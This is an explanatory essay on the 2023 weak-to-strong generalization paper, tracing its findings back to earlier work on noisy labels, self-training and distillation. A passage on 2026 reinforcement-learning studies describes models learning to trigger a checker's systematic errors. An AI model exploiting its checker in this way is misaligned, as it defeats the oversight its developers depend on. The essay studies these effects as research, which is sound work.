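# Which earlier results on imperfect labels anticipated the 2023 weak-to-strong findings

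## The 2023 experiment and the earlier study of imperfect labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine-learning model, trained on answers from a less capable model, becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and measured it on language, chess and preference tasks. Developers steer current language models largely through human ratings of their outputs, and ratings help only as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. To study what happens when a future model becomes more capable than its raters, the team used a small model in place of the human raters and a large model in place of the future one.

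By 2023, researchers had been studying training on partly wrong labels for decades. Their work on noisy labels, self-training and distillation bears directly on the OpenAI result. Only some of the 2023 findings repeat results already reported in those fields, and identifying which ones takes some care because the earlier experiments rarely match the new one in every respect.

### Three training runs

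The experiment consists of three training runs, which the team repeated for many pairs of models. Each run starts with a base model, which has been pretrained on large amounts of text but not yet adapted to a particular task. Fine-tuning is the much shorter training that then adapts it.

In the first run, the researchers fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. They then use its predictions on a second set of examples, including its errors, as the weak labels. The second set must be new to the supervisor because models tend to do unusually well on examples they have trained on, so labels for those examples would contain fewer errors than the supervisor makes in general. For the language tasks, the researchers therefore split each dataset in half and keep questions that share a premise in the same half.

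In the second run, they fine-tune a large model on the weak labels alone to produce the strong student. In the third, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which represents what the large model can do on the task without label errors.

All the language models belong to the GPT-4 family. They share an architecture and a pretraining dataset but differ in size, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small member of this family, not the model OpenAI released as GPT-2.

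The tasks fall into three families. The first is 22 public language datasets on subjects such as science questions, sentiment, commonsense reasoning and ethics. The team turned each into a two-class task, so that a multiple-choice question, for example, became several question-and-answer pairs, each either right or wrong. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The second family is chess puzzles, in which the model must write the best next move. Supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles and students on another 50,000, and the team tested them on 5,000 more. The third is reward modelling for ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use those predictions to train an assistant. The "correct" label in this family is the response a human labeller chose.

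### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of test inputs, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has closed 5 points of a 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.25, or 25%. A PGR of 1 means the student does as well as if all its labels had been correct, and 0 means it does no better than its supervisor. A student that reproduced all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would therefore score 0, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out in its replication of the experiment. That student would still have fully met its literal training objective.

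Like any ratio, PGR is sensitive to its denominator, which is the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the ceiling in the example had been 80%, the same five-point gain would have given a PGR of 50%. When the ceiling is only a point or two above the supervisor, chance variation in the test set can move PGR from near 0% to near 100%. On four of EleutherAI's 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1. That left almost no gap to recover, so the team dropped those datasets.

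Later papers still use the measure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same three steps and the same formula. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used PGR to score AI agents that search for better training methods. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods by hand on a chat-preference task and reached 0.23 at best, while the agents reached 0.97. But when the team applied one of the agents' better methods to a production model, the improvement was within the noise. A high PGR is measured on one pair of models and one dataset, and may not carry over to others.

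### The main findings

The 2023 paper reports many results. These are the ones with the most obvious relatives in earlier research:

1. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing of models, in all three task families.
2. Labels of equal accuracy produced very different students, depending on which examples carried the wrong labels.
3. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did.
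4. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell within a single pass through the data, so that early stopping would have helped.
5. An added loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers improved accuracy on most of the language datasets.
6. Image models showed the effect too, including students whose pretraining had involved no class labels.

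The share of the gap that the students recovered depended heavily on the task. The table shows results for plain fine-tuning, without the added loss term. A soft label gives a probability for each class, while a hard label gives a single answer.

| Task family | Weak labels | Passes through the data | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | soft | 2, with early stopping judged on weak labels | typically about half for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor; rises with student size |
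| Chess puzzles | hard | 5, no early stopping | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models are close in size; falls with student size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | soft | 1, no early stopping | roughly 10%, almost never above 20% |

One half is a typical value, and some results were lower. For the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student, the median over the language datasets was about 25%. OpenAI's announcement of 14 December 2023, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, describes a GPT-2-level model eliciting "most of GPT‑4's capabilities". That stronger result required the added loss term and applies to the language tasks.

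The three families in the table differ in the form of the labels, the length of training and the stopping rule as well as in content, so the table also can't safely be read as a ranking of subjects. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between language tasks and reward modelling as unexplained.

The basic effect also appears in openly available models, not just OpenAI's private ones. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters as supervisor and Llama 3 with eight billion as student, and found a positive PGR on all 21 of its remaining datasets. Its standard recipe included the added loss term, but this made little difference at that scale.

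### Accuracy and agreement

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. On two-class tasks, simple arithmetic ties it to accuracy. Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy, *c* the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student matches, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that the student matches. With only two possible answers, a student that departs from a wrong answer must be right. So:

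student accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

agreement = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

For example, a supervisor might label 100 test inputs and get 70 right. Suppose the student matches 63 (90%) of the supervisor's correct answers and 18 (60%) of its 30 wrong ones, and correctly answers the other 12 inputs that the supervisor got wrong. The student's accuracy is then 63 + 12 = 75%, and its agreement with the supervisor is 63 + 18 = 81%.

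The student's gain is the number of errors it corrects minus the number it introduces, here 12 − 7 = 5. The student's agreement with the supervisor, 81%, is higher than the supervisor's own accuracy of 70%, so the student must have copied some errors. Burns and colleagues observed this pattern in all three task families. The two formulas also imply that a student's accuracy exceeds its agreement exactly when it copies fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

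Overall agreement, however, does not determine the student's accuracy. A second student might match 56 of the supervisor's 70 correct answers and 25 of its 30 wrong ones. It would also agree with the supervisor on 81 inputs, but it would be right on only 61, fewer than the supervisor's 70. Telling the two students apart requires counting agreement separately on the supervisor's correct and wrong answers. The identity holds for the language datasets and for reward modelling, but not for chess, where a student can replace one bad move with another.

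On two-class tasks, then, disagreement sets an upper limit on the gain: a student that differs from its supervisor on 19 inputs can gain at most 19 points, and it can also lose that many. For tasks with numerical answers, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound in the other direction. They measure error by the average squared difference, and call the student's error relative to the weak labels the misfit. Their theorem is:

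student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

The student improves on the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor's among all the functions the student can represent. If those functions form a convex set (any weighted average of two members is also a member) and include the true function, a version of Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. Fine-tuning only the last linear layer of a network makes the set convex. Including the true function is harder, and a relaxed version of the result adds error terms for students that can only approximate it.

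This rule does not hold for two-class accuracy. In the worked example, the disagreement is 19 points and the gain is 5. Charikar and colleagues present their theorem as a precise form of the 2023 paper's observation that the gain grows with disagreement. They also connect it to older theory that bounds a classifier's error by its disagreement with other classifiers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) adds a link to co-training, an older method in which two classifiers label examples for each other.

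### Three earlier lines of research

Research on noisy labels concerns datasets in which some labels are wrong, usually because non-experts supplied them or a program took them from the text around an image. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reviews 62 methods for training on such data and cites error rates between 8.0% and 38.5% in real datasets. Most of this work has no teacher model and treats errors as correct labels that were changed with some probability. In the simplest case, every label has the same chance of flipping to any other class. In other cases the chance depends on the true class, so a dog is mislabelled as a cat more often than as a fish. With instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the particular input, so a blurred photo of a dog is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. Song and colleagues note that most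 existing algorithms assume the errors do not depend on the input once the true class is known. The main danger described in this literature is memorisation, in which a large network can fit every wrong label in its training data and then does poorly on new data.

In self-training, the teacher is the model itself or an earlier copy of it. A researcher usually trains a model on a small set of correct labels, uses it to label a large unlabelled set, and trains again on the result. Teacher and student are typically equally capable, and the correct labels remain available throughout. Researchers hope that the model's errors are scattered thinly enough for a second round of training to remove them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes the assumption behind several proofs in this area, called expansion. Roughly, wrongly labelled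 examples must have many correctly labelled neighbours. A model that gives similar inputs the same answer cannot then reproduce an error without also getting the neighbours wrong, which raises its training loss.

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, often as soft labels. It began as a way to compress models, as *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) recounts. In the standard case, the teacher is larger and better than the student, and the student may also receive some correct labels. The best result hoped for in compression is a student that copies its teacher perfectly, which would have a PGR of 0 in the 2023 experiment. Researchers still found students that surpassed their teachers, and the later "born-again" networks used the same design for student and teacher.

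Boosting, a fourth field, uses the same vocabulary but addresses a different problem. Charikar and colleagues trace the idea of turning a weak learner into a strong one back to it. Boosting trains many simple classifiers in sequence, each concentrating on examples that the previous ones got wrong, and combines their votes. In the standard procedure, the individual classifiers are weak but the labels are correct, so boosting offers no precedent for learning from a weak supervisor's mistaken labels.

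### What makes an earlier result comparable

An earlier experiment can show the same effect as the 2023 paper for a different reason, so how much a resemblance matters depends on four conditions.

The most important question about an earlier result is whether it relied on errors that average out. Suppose that 30% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong at random. With unlimited data, the majority label among similar inputs is the true one, and a model that fits the labels as well as possible recovers the truth. A weak supervisor's errors don't average out in this way, because it is a fixed function of the input and always gives the same input the same label. Given unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible student would converge on the supervisor, errors included, and PGR would be 0, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. They class the errors of weak models as instance-dependent noise. Lang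 and colleagues doubt that even this category fits, since the errors aren't random and the probability of one at any given input is either 0 or 1. Such errors can be treated as the limiting case of instance-dependent noise, and the choice of name matters little here.

The relative strength of student and teacher also matters. Burns and colleagues wanted to study very large gaps, which they compare to a third-grader supervising a twelfth-grader, so a study with an equal or stronger teacher is a different experiment. Size is an imperfect guide to strength, however. Charikar and colleagues found that with little data, a less expressive model can form the better internal representation and so count as the stronger model. Accuracy after training on correct labels is a safer measure, and PGR uses it.

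The 2023 student received no correct labels, although its supervisor had trained on them. If the student in an earlier experiment trained on correct labels as well as the teacher's, the correct labels could account for some or all of its advantage. The OpenAI team did use correct labels to measure accuracy while developing its methods, but it held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end.

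Pretraining is the last condition. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels need only bring out an ability a pretrained student already has, rather than teach it the task. They cite two earlier studies, by Furlanello and colleagues in 2018 and Xie and colleagues in 2020, in which students were at least as capable as their teachers, but note that both studies started from randomly initialised networks and used correct labels. Pretraining also complicates the 2023 results, because the pretraining text probably contained material close to some of the test tasks.

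These conditions lead to three possible verdicts. A 2023 finding was known if someone had already reported the same effect under comparable conditions. It was partly known if someone had reported the effect but at least one condition differed in a way that matters, meaning that an experiment or a sound argument gives reason to expect that changing the condition would change the outcome. For example, a student that beat its teacher with the help of correct labels is a partial precedent. A finding was new if no earlier report has turned up. This last verdict is the least secure, since a single overlooked paper could overturn it.

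## Random errors and learnable errors in labels

Burns and colleagues found that labels of equal accuracy can produce very different students. The difference depends on which errors average out. Random errors do so given enough data, and the oldest theory of noisy labels shows how much is needed. Errors that the student can predict from the input don't average out, and the student learns them along with the task.

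### Why random errors cancel

Take a task with two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that every label has the same chance *e* of flipping. An input can then show label 1 in two ways. Its true label is 1 and escapes the flip, or its true label is 0 and flips. Adding the two probabilities gives:

P(observed label 1) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × P(true label 1)

If the true probability is 0.9 and *e* is 0.3, the observed probability is 0.66. As long as *e* is below one half, the noise moves the probability towards one half but never past it. The more likely class therefore stays more likely, and a large enough sample reveals it.

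*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) calculated how much data a learner needs when each label is flipped with probability *e*. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of them correct, and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong on a share *r* of inputs disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *r*. With *e* = 0.3, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of inputs disagrees with 34%. The noise has narrowed the gap between the two rules from ten percentage points to four. The sample needed to tell two rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The learner therefore needs 6.25 times as many labels at *e* = 0.3 as it would without noise, and 100 times as many at *e* = 0.45.

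Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the full bound. To find, with probability 1 − δ, a rule whose true error is below ε among *N* candidates, it is enough to have

*m* ≥ 2 / (ε² (1 − 2*e*)²) × ln(2*N*/δ)

labels. For 1,000 candidates, a tolerance of 10% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2,100 labels when *e* is close to zero and 13,200 when it is 0.3. Perfectly clean labels need only about 100, by a different argument, because a single disagreement then eliminates a candidate. Angluin and Laird report that Laird had already tightened the noisy bound so that it grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the tighter version to infinite families of rules, and there too the cost grows with the inverse square of the distance between *e* and one half.

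All this depends on the wrong label never being the more common one at any input, which uniform flipping guarantees. The flip rate can vary from input to input without doing damage if it stays below some bound under one half everywhere. Diochnos discusses this case under the name Massart noise. A rule that differs from the true rule at some input then matches only the minority of labels there, so it fits the labels worse, provided the true rule is among the candidates. Diochnos shows that the amount of data needed does not rise even if an adversary decides, each time a coin toss allows it, whether to flip the label.

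Angluin and Laird also constructed a case in which the condition fails. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and the correct answer for both is "positive". Input *a* makes up 10% of the data, and 60% of its labels are wrong. Input *b* makes up the other 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, which is still less than half, but a rule that calls only *a* negative disagrees with 47.2%. With more data, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements becomes more likely to pick the wrong one.

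A weak supervisor is an extreme case of this kind because its errors are fixed for each input. But its student does not necessarily learn every error. When a few mislabeled inputs are scattered among similar inputs with correct labels, and the student cannot distinguish between them, the errors behave much like random ones. If the student can distinguish them, it fits the labels best by reproducing the errors. Whether an error is learnable therefore depends on both the supervisor and the student, and a theory of fixed teacher errors has to describe both.

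Random errors are also easier to detect than learnable ones. Angluin and Laird estimate the noise rate from how often the best-fitting rule disagrees with the labels. When labels are flipped at random, this disagreement rate converges to the true noise rate, *e*. When the student can copy the supervisor exactly, the disagreement rate is zero, so the same method would estimate that the labels contain no errors, even if the supervisor makes many.

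### Training on mostly wrong labels

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) open *Who Said What* with a clear demonstration of random label errors cancelling out in a neural network, under the heading "Beating the Teacher". They trained a small network on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, after changing each label to one of the nine wrong digits with a fixed probability. They corrupted the labels once, before training, so that only other images of the same digit, and not repeated passes over one image, could average out its error.

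The network's test error was 1.01% with clean training labels, 2.29% with half of the labels wrong, and 8.23% with 80% wrong. If the corrupted labels count as the supervisor, the PGR is 0.97 with half of the labels wrong and 0.91 with 80% wrong, far above what plain fine-tuning typically recovered in the 2023 paper.

The 80% figure is possible because the correct label is still the most common one. Among images of a 3, 20% carry the label 3, while the other 80% are spread over nine digits, which get about 8.9% each. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With *K* classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the true class remains the most common label until the error rate reaches (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten digits. Below that rate, a network that would converge on the true label probabilities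 given unlimited data reaches the best possible accuracy without any special treatment of the noise.

They credit the two-class version to a 1992 paper by Lugosi, "Learning with an unreliable teacher", which also covers flips that are more common in one class than in the other. Such uneven noise can raise the final error by a factor of up to 1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2 max(α, β)), where α and β are the two flip rates. Rates of 30% and 10% can double it. This only matters where the task has some unavoidable error, because the factor multiplies that error.

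Random errors cancel out only when there are many labels. Guan and colleagues propose measuring the value of a noisy label by its mutual information with the correct class, meaning the number of bits it carries about that class. For ten equally common digits, a label that is wrong half the time carries about 22% of the information in a correct one, and a label that is wrong 80% of the time carries about 2%. By that measure, the 50,000 labels in the hardest of the three experiments carried roughly as much information as 1,000 clean ones.

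Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, went further but used a different design, diluting a fixed set of correct labels with random ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on MNIST, although only about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. On harder image datasets they stopped at lower ratios, reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels per correct one and 70% on ImageNet with five. The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses.

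Most of the noisy examples in these experiments were repeats of the same images with new random labels, which might have made the errors too easy to average out. When the team drew the noisy examples from fresh images on MNIST instead, the results hardly changed.

A network computes each update from a batch of examples. In their account, the updates favored by random labels within a batch point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those favored by the slightly more frequent correct labels add up. Larger batches made training more robust, as this explanation predicts. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch by writing the average effect of the noise directly into the training objective, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

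Because real batches and datasets are finite, training with random labels takes more data. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels at a ratio of ten random labels to one, and about 10,000 at fifty to one. Rolnick and colleagues describe this as slightly faster than linear growth in correct labels. Counting all labels, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. Meanwhile, the share of labels guaranteed correct fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51. If the data needed grew with the inverse square of that share, it would grow by a factor of 21.5. Angluin and Laird's theorem concerns two classes and a finite list of rules, but its inverse-square law comes close to describing a deep network on ten classes.

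The paper also tests structured noise, in which the wrong labels favour certain classes. At 20 noisy labels per correct one, the researchers gradually raised the frequency of the leading wrong class until it equalled that of the correct class. They ran three versions, favouring the classes that a network most easily confuses, the least confusable ones, or classes in random order. In all three, accuracy stayed near the level for uniform noise until the two frequencies were almost equal, then dropped. The noise depended on the true class but not on the particular image, and no wrong class was more frequent than the correct one.

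### The dispute over what the curves show

In 2024, participants on an online forum about AI alignment argued over the results of Rolnick and colleagues on structured noise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had warned that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", which a capable model would learn along with the task. One participant cited the results as evidence against this warning, since networks had generalised well even when the wrong labels tended to be classes easily confused with the right ones.

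A critic replied that the experiment never tests the worrying case, in which the label humans would give most often is wrong. A network that learns label frequencies and outputs the most frequent class will be right while the true class is the most common label, right about half the time when it ties with a wrong class, and almost always wrong once the wrong class is more common. MNIST accuracy under structured noise does fall from nearly 90% to about 50% at the tie, where the curve ends. The first participant answered that being wrong often, but not most of the time, is also an error that can be described compactly, and that it did little harm. The participant added that under the critic's account, accuracy should stay flat until the tie, but ImageNet accuracy declines steadily as random labels are added.

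The critic has the stronger argument. A shortage of data produces the steady decline, which disappears in the infinite-batch simulation on MNIST. The theorems for random noise also show that learning breaks down at the tie. But an experiment that stops at the tie cannot confirm Yudkowsky's warning either, and the critic conceded that the experiment was not very relevant either way.

The critic then turned to the 2023 paper and, from rough values read off its graphs, estimated the supervisor's accuracy on the language tasks at 60% and supposed that the student matches 90% of the supervisor's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student would then be wrong on 34% of inputs, and 28 of those 34 percentage points would come from repeating the supervisor's wrong answers. The critic concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance.

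Another participant pointed out that the student can make the same error as its supervisor without copying it. Some questions are hard for both models, and two models trained separately on correct labels would also both fail on many of them. The 28 points are therefore an upper limit on copying. Separating the two causes requires knowing how often the student would have given the same wrong answers without the supervisor. The same participant thought the strongest reason for caution came from the experiments with artificial errors in Appendix E of the 2023 paper.

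### Errors that the student can copy exactly

These experiments cover the case that Rolnick and colleagues left out. Burns and colleagues began with SciQ, a dataset of science questions, and ran every question through a mid-sized language model to extract a long list of internal features. The supervisors and students were linear probes, simple classifiers that assign a weight to each feature while the language model stays fixed. Each supervisor could use only the first *k* features on the list. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features a weight of zero. The supervisors trained on 10,000 correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 questions for the student.

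The student barely improved on its supervisor and copied many of its errors. The two still disagreed on some examples, probably because the student had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

Next the team replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and flipped a random selection, so that their accuracy exactly matched that of the earlier labels. The same kind of student became much more accurate than these labels. In the third version, the team added random flips to the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The student's accuracy ended up close to that of the supervisor before the flips, because training had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own, learnable errors.

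Two sets of labels can be equally accurate yet train students to different accuracies. One set might come directly from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. Another might come from a supervisor that is right 80% of the time, with one label in six then flipped at random, which also lowers the accuracy of the labels to 70%. Given plenty of data, a student that can copy either supervisor would end near 70% with the first set and near 80% with the second.

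Burns and colleagues then moved to their language datasets and compared six sets of labels with the same error rate. One came from an actual weak supervisor. For the others they started from correct labels and flipped:

- a random selection of examples;
- the examples with the longest prompts;
- the examples with the shortest prompts;
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident;
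- the examples on which that model was most confidently correct.

The PGR varied widely between the six, on the same tasks and at the same label accuracy, and so did the course of training. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training, learning the signal without the errors. With errors tied to prompt length, which are very easy to detect, students began to fit the errors much sooner than they fitted a real weak model's errors. Burns and colleagues note that it is trivial to choose an error pattern that generalises well, such as random noise, but that little can be learned from such patterns about supervision by humans.

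The most extreme test added to every prompt a sentence that stated whether the weak supervisor thought the answer was correct and asked for the student's view. A student could then match its training labels perfectly by reading only that sentence. The average PGR for plain fine-tuning fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 (±0.003). With the paper's added loss term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with wide variation between tasks.

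Making the errors trivial to copy was enough to remove the effect, even though the supervisor, the student and the accuracy of the labels stayed the same. Real human errors are harder to copy than a sentence in the prompt and easier to copy than coin flips, but the experiment doesn't show where between the two they fall. The medical data in Guan and colleagues' paper suggest that human labels contain both random and learnable errors. Two doctors grading the same eye photograph agreed 55.4% of the time, while a doctor who regraded a photograph later gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. The differences between a doctor's own two grades look random. Doctors disagreed with each other more often than with themselves, which suggests that each also has consistent habits of judgement that a model could learn.

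### Earlier work on errors that depend on the input

Research on noisy labels had found for several years that random flips understate the harm label errors can do. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) adapted an idea from distillation to generate errors that depend on each image's features, so that the images most like another class get that class's label. These errors damaged networks more than errors that depended only on the class. *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that networks easily fit feature-dependent errors from the start of training, along with the correct labels, but take longer to fit random errors. Burns and colleagues saw a similar contrast between errors tied to prompt length and random flips.

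*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) derives the worst case for label noise. A given number of flipped labels does the most damage on inputs where the true class has the smallest lead, because there the flips can give a wrong class the majority. The paper therefore argues that any evaluation of label noise that ignores the input "is optimistic". Song and colleagues describe a statistical test on Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs from the web, that rejected the assumption that its label errors are independent of the image. They add that methods for selecting correctly labelled examples work less well when the errors depend on the input.

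The closest precedent is *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), which fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on two kinds of bad labels. When the researchers replaced 70% of the labels with random wrong ones, accuracy fell by only about 10%. In one of the two English datasets they used, which has four topics, texts on a given topic would still get the correct label 30% of the time and each wrong label about 23%, so the correct label would still be the most common. But accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with clean labels on Hausa news labelled by weak supervision, a cheap automatic method that tends to repeat the same mistake on similar texts. Half of those labels were wrong. The two results come from different languages and datasets, so the type of error may not explain all of the difference. The paper concludes that experience with deliberately added errors may not carry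 over to weak supervision.

On this evidence, the general finding that the pattern of label errors matters as well as their number was known before 2023. Earlier studies had reported it for networks trained from scratch and for a pretrained language model, in both cases without correct labels to help the student. The 2023 experiments are better controlled than the BERT comparison because they hold the dataset and label accuracy fixed and change only which labels are wrong. The test that puts the supervisor's label in the prompt appears to be new as an experiment, but its outcome is what the older theory would predict, since a student that can easily reproduce its labels perfectly gains nothing by departing from them.

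### Which errors students inherit

Work from 2026 examines which of a supervisor's errors are passed on to the model it trains. Some of this work concerns reinforcement learning in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards the ones it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that if the checker errs at random, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of 1 minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones. When both rates equal *e*, this factor is 1 − 2*e*, as in Angluin and Laird's theorem. Systematic errors, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain keyword, don't follow this rule because the model can learn to trigger them. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors could slow training, halt its progress or ruin the model, depending on the type of error. The model can seek out the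 checker's mistakes because it writes its own answers, whereas a student in the 2023 experiment cannot because it trains on a fixed set of examples.

Distillation studies have begun to measure shared errors before and after training, a comparison missing from the forum debate. *HuluOPD* (2026) trained lightweight medical models on the outputs of specialist models, using questions supplied without correct answers. When a student and its teacher were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 55% of cases for one student and 44% for the other before training, and in 72% and 65% afterwards. Most of the agreement on wrong answers therefore existed before training, which added 17 and 21 points. The students became more accurate overall but less accurate on the 27,348 questions that the teacher got wrong. Their gains grew with the teacher's lead over them and disappeared where it had none,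 so these experiments show students inheriting errors but no weak-to-strong effect.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) finds the same pattern in particle physics, where the task is to identify what produced a spray of particles in a collider. Students inherited their own teacher's particular mistakes, and two students with different architectures made almost the same predictions when they had the same teacher. Distillation removed many more mistakes than it added, except on groups of inputs where a student trained without a teacher would have beaten the teacher. On those inputs, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes, which weak-to-strong training needs to avoid.

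Theory for linear models explains how copying and correction can happen in the same student. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that a student copies its teacher's error one to one along the directions in the data that it learns, and suppresses the error along the rest. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state the consequence for choosing a supervisor. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. For a student that learns the closest function to its labels within a fixed linear family, the errors split as follows:

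supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + *A*

Here *A* is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that its family of functions can express, and the rest is filtered out. The student beats its supervisor when the filtered part is larger than *A*. In one of their examples, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases that differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component of that error. The student's error is 3 when it cannot and 6 when it can. Burns and colleagues' linear probes on SciQ are at the unfavourable extreme, since their student could represent everything its supervisors could.

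The result holds for squared error and for linear students whose training settings don't change with the labels. It doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole network, as in the main 2023 experiments. Even for these linear students, Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot reveal whether a student will do better or worse than its supervisor. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisor predictions and students. In one, training on the first supervisor's labels gives a student whose error is 1 higher than the supervisor's, and in the other it gives a student whose error is 3 lower. In at least one of these worlds, any procedure that sees no correct labels must be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improves on the supervisor. Some correct labels are therefore needed, but perhaps not many, because the number required to choose well among several supervisors depends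 on how many supervisors there are and how much their students differ, not on the size of the student's representation.

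## Student models more accurate than their teacher models

The central 2023 finding is that students outperform their supervisors, even though a supervisor's errors are fixed and don't average out as random errors do. Between 2017 and 2020, four groups reported students that outperformed teachers whose errors were also fixed, and theory going back to 1998 gave conditions under which this should happen. In most of these experiments, however, the students had some access to correct labels, which accounts for much of their advantage.

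### Born-again networks

In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained an image network until it stopped improving. They then trained a second network of the same design, from a new random start, to reproduce the first network's output probabilities. Their main tests used DenseNets, a family of image networks, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The smallest teacher had a test error of 18.25%, and its student had 16.95%. At three larger sizes, the students' error was 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points lower than their teachers'. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, five of eight students improved on their teachers.

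Burns and colleagues distinguish this work from their own partly because its students had access to correct labels. The students behind the CIFAR-100 figures actually trained on the teacher's outputs alone, and adding the correct labels to the training objective made them slightly worse (17.68% test error for the smallest). But the teachers labelled the same images they had trained on, and Furlanello and colleagues note that teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training sets. A teacher with a test error of 18.25% could therefore pass on labels that were almost all correct. These students had few wrong labels to overcome, and the teacher's outputs gave them some information beyond the correct answers.

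Two control experiments examined that extra information. In one, the researchers shuffled the teacher's probabilities for all classes except its top choice, which removed the information about which classes resemble one another. In the other, they trained on the correct labels and used the teacher's confidence only to weight each image. The smallest network's error was 17.84% in both cases, so a little under a third of the original gain remained.

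In language modelling, by contrast, the students improved only when the training objective included the correct next word as well as the teacher's predictions. Furlanello and colleagues suggest this may be because the language teachers, unlike the image teachers, were far from fitting their training data.

Another experiment resembles the 2023 design more closely because the teachers were weaker than the student. A DenseNet that had an error of 17.69% when trained on correct labels learned instead from four smaller or less accurate networks of another type. The weakest teacher had an error of 30.05% and its student 24.93%, a PGR of 0.41. The best teacher had an error of 19.08% and its student 16.79%, which is lower than the DenseNet's error with correct labels. The weakest teacher was also very small and may not have fitted all of its training labels, so its student could have been trained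 on some wrong labels. It is unclear how many, so the experiment is only a suggestive precedent.

### Noisy Student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019), a teacher model trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs reached 85.0% accuracy on ImageNet. It then labelled new photographs from a collection of 300 million, of which the researchers kept 81 million. A student with about seven times as many parameters trained on the old and new photographs together and reached 87.6%. Two more rounds, each with the latest student as teacher, raised accuracy to 88.4%.

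The same large network reached 85.5% when it trained on the correct labels alone. The PGR formula would therefore give the first student a score of 5.2, but that score means little here because the student had all of the ceiling model's training data plus 81 million more images.

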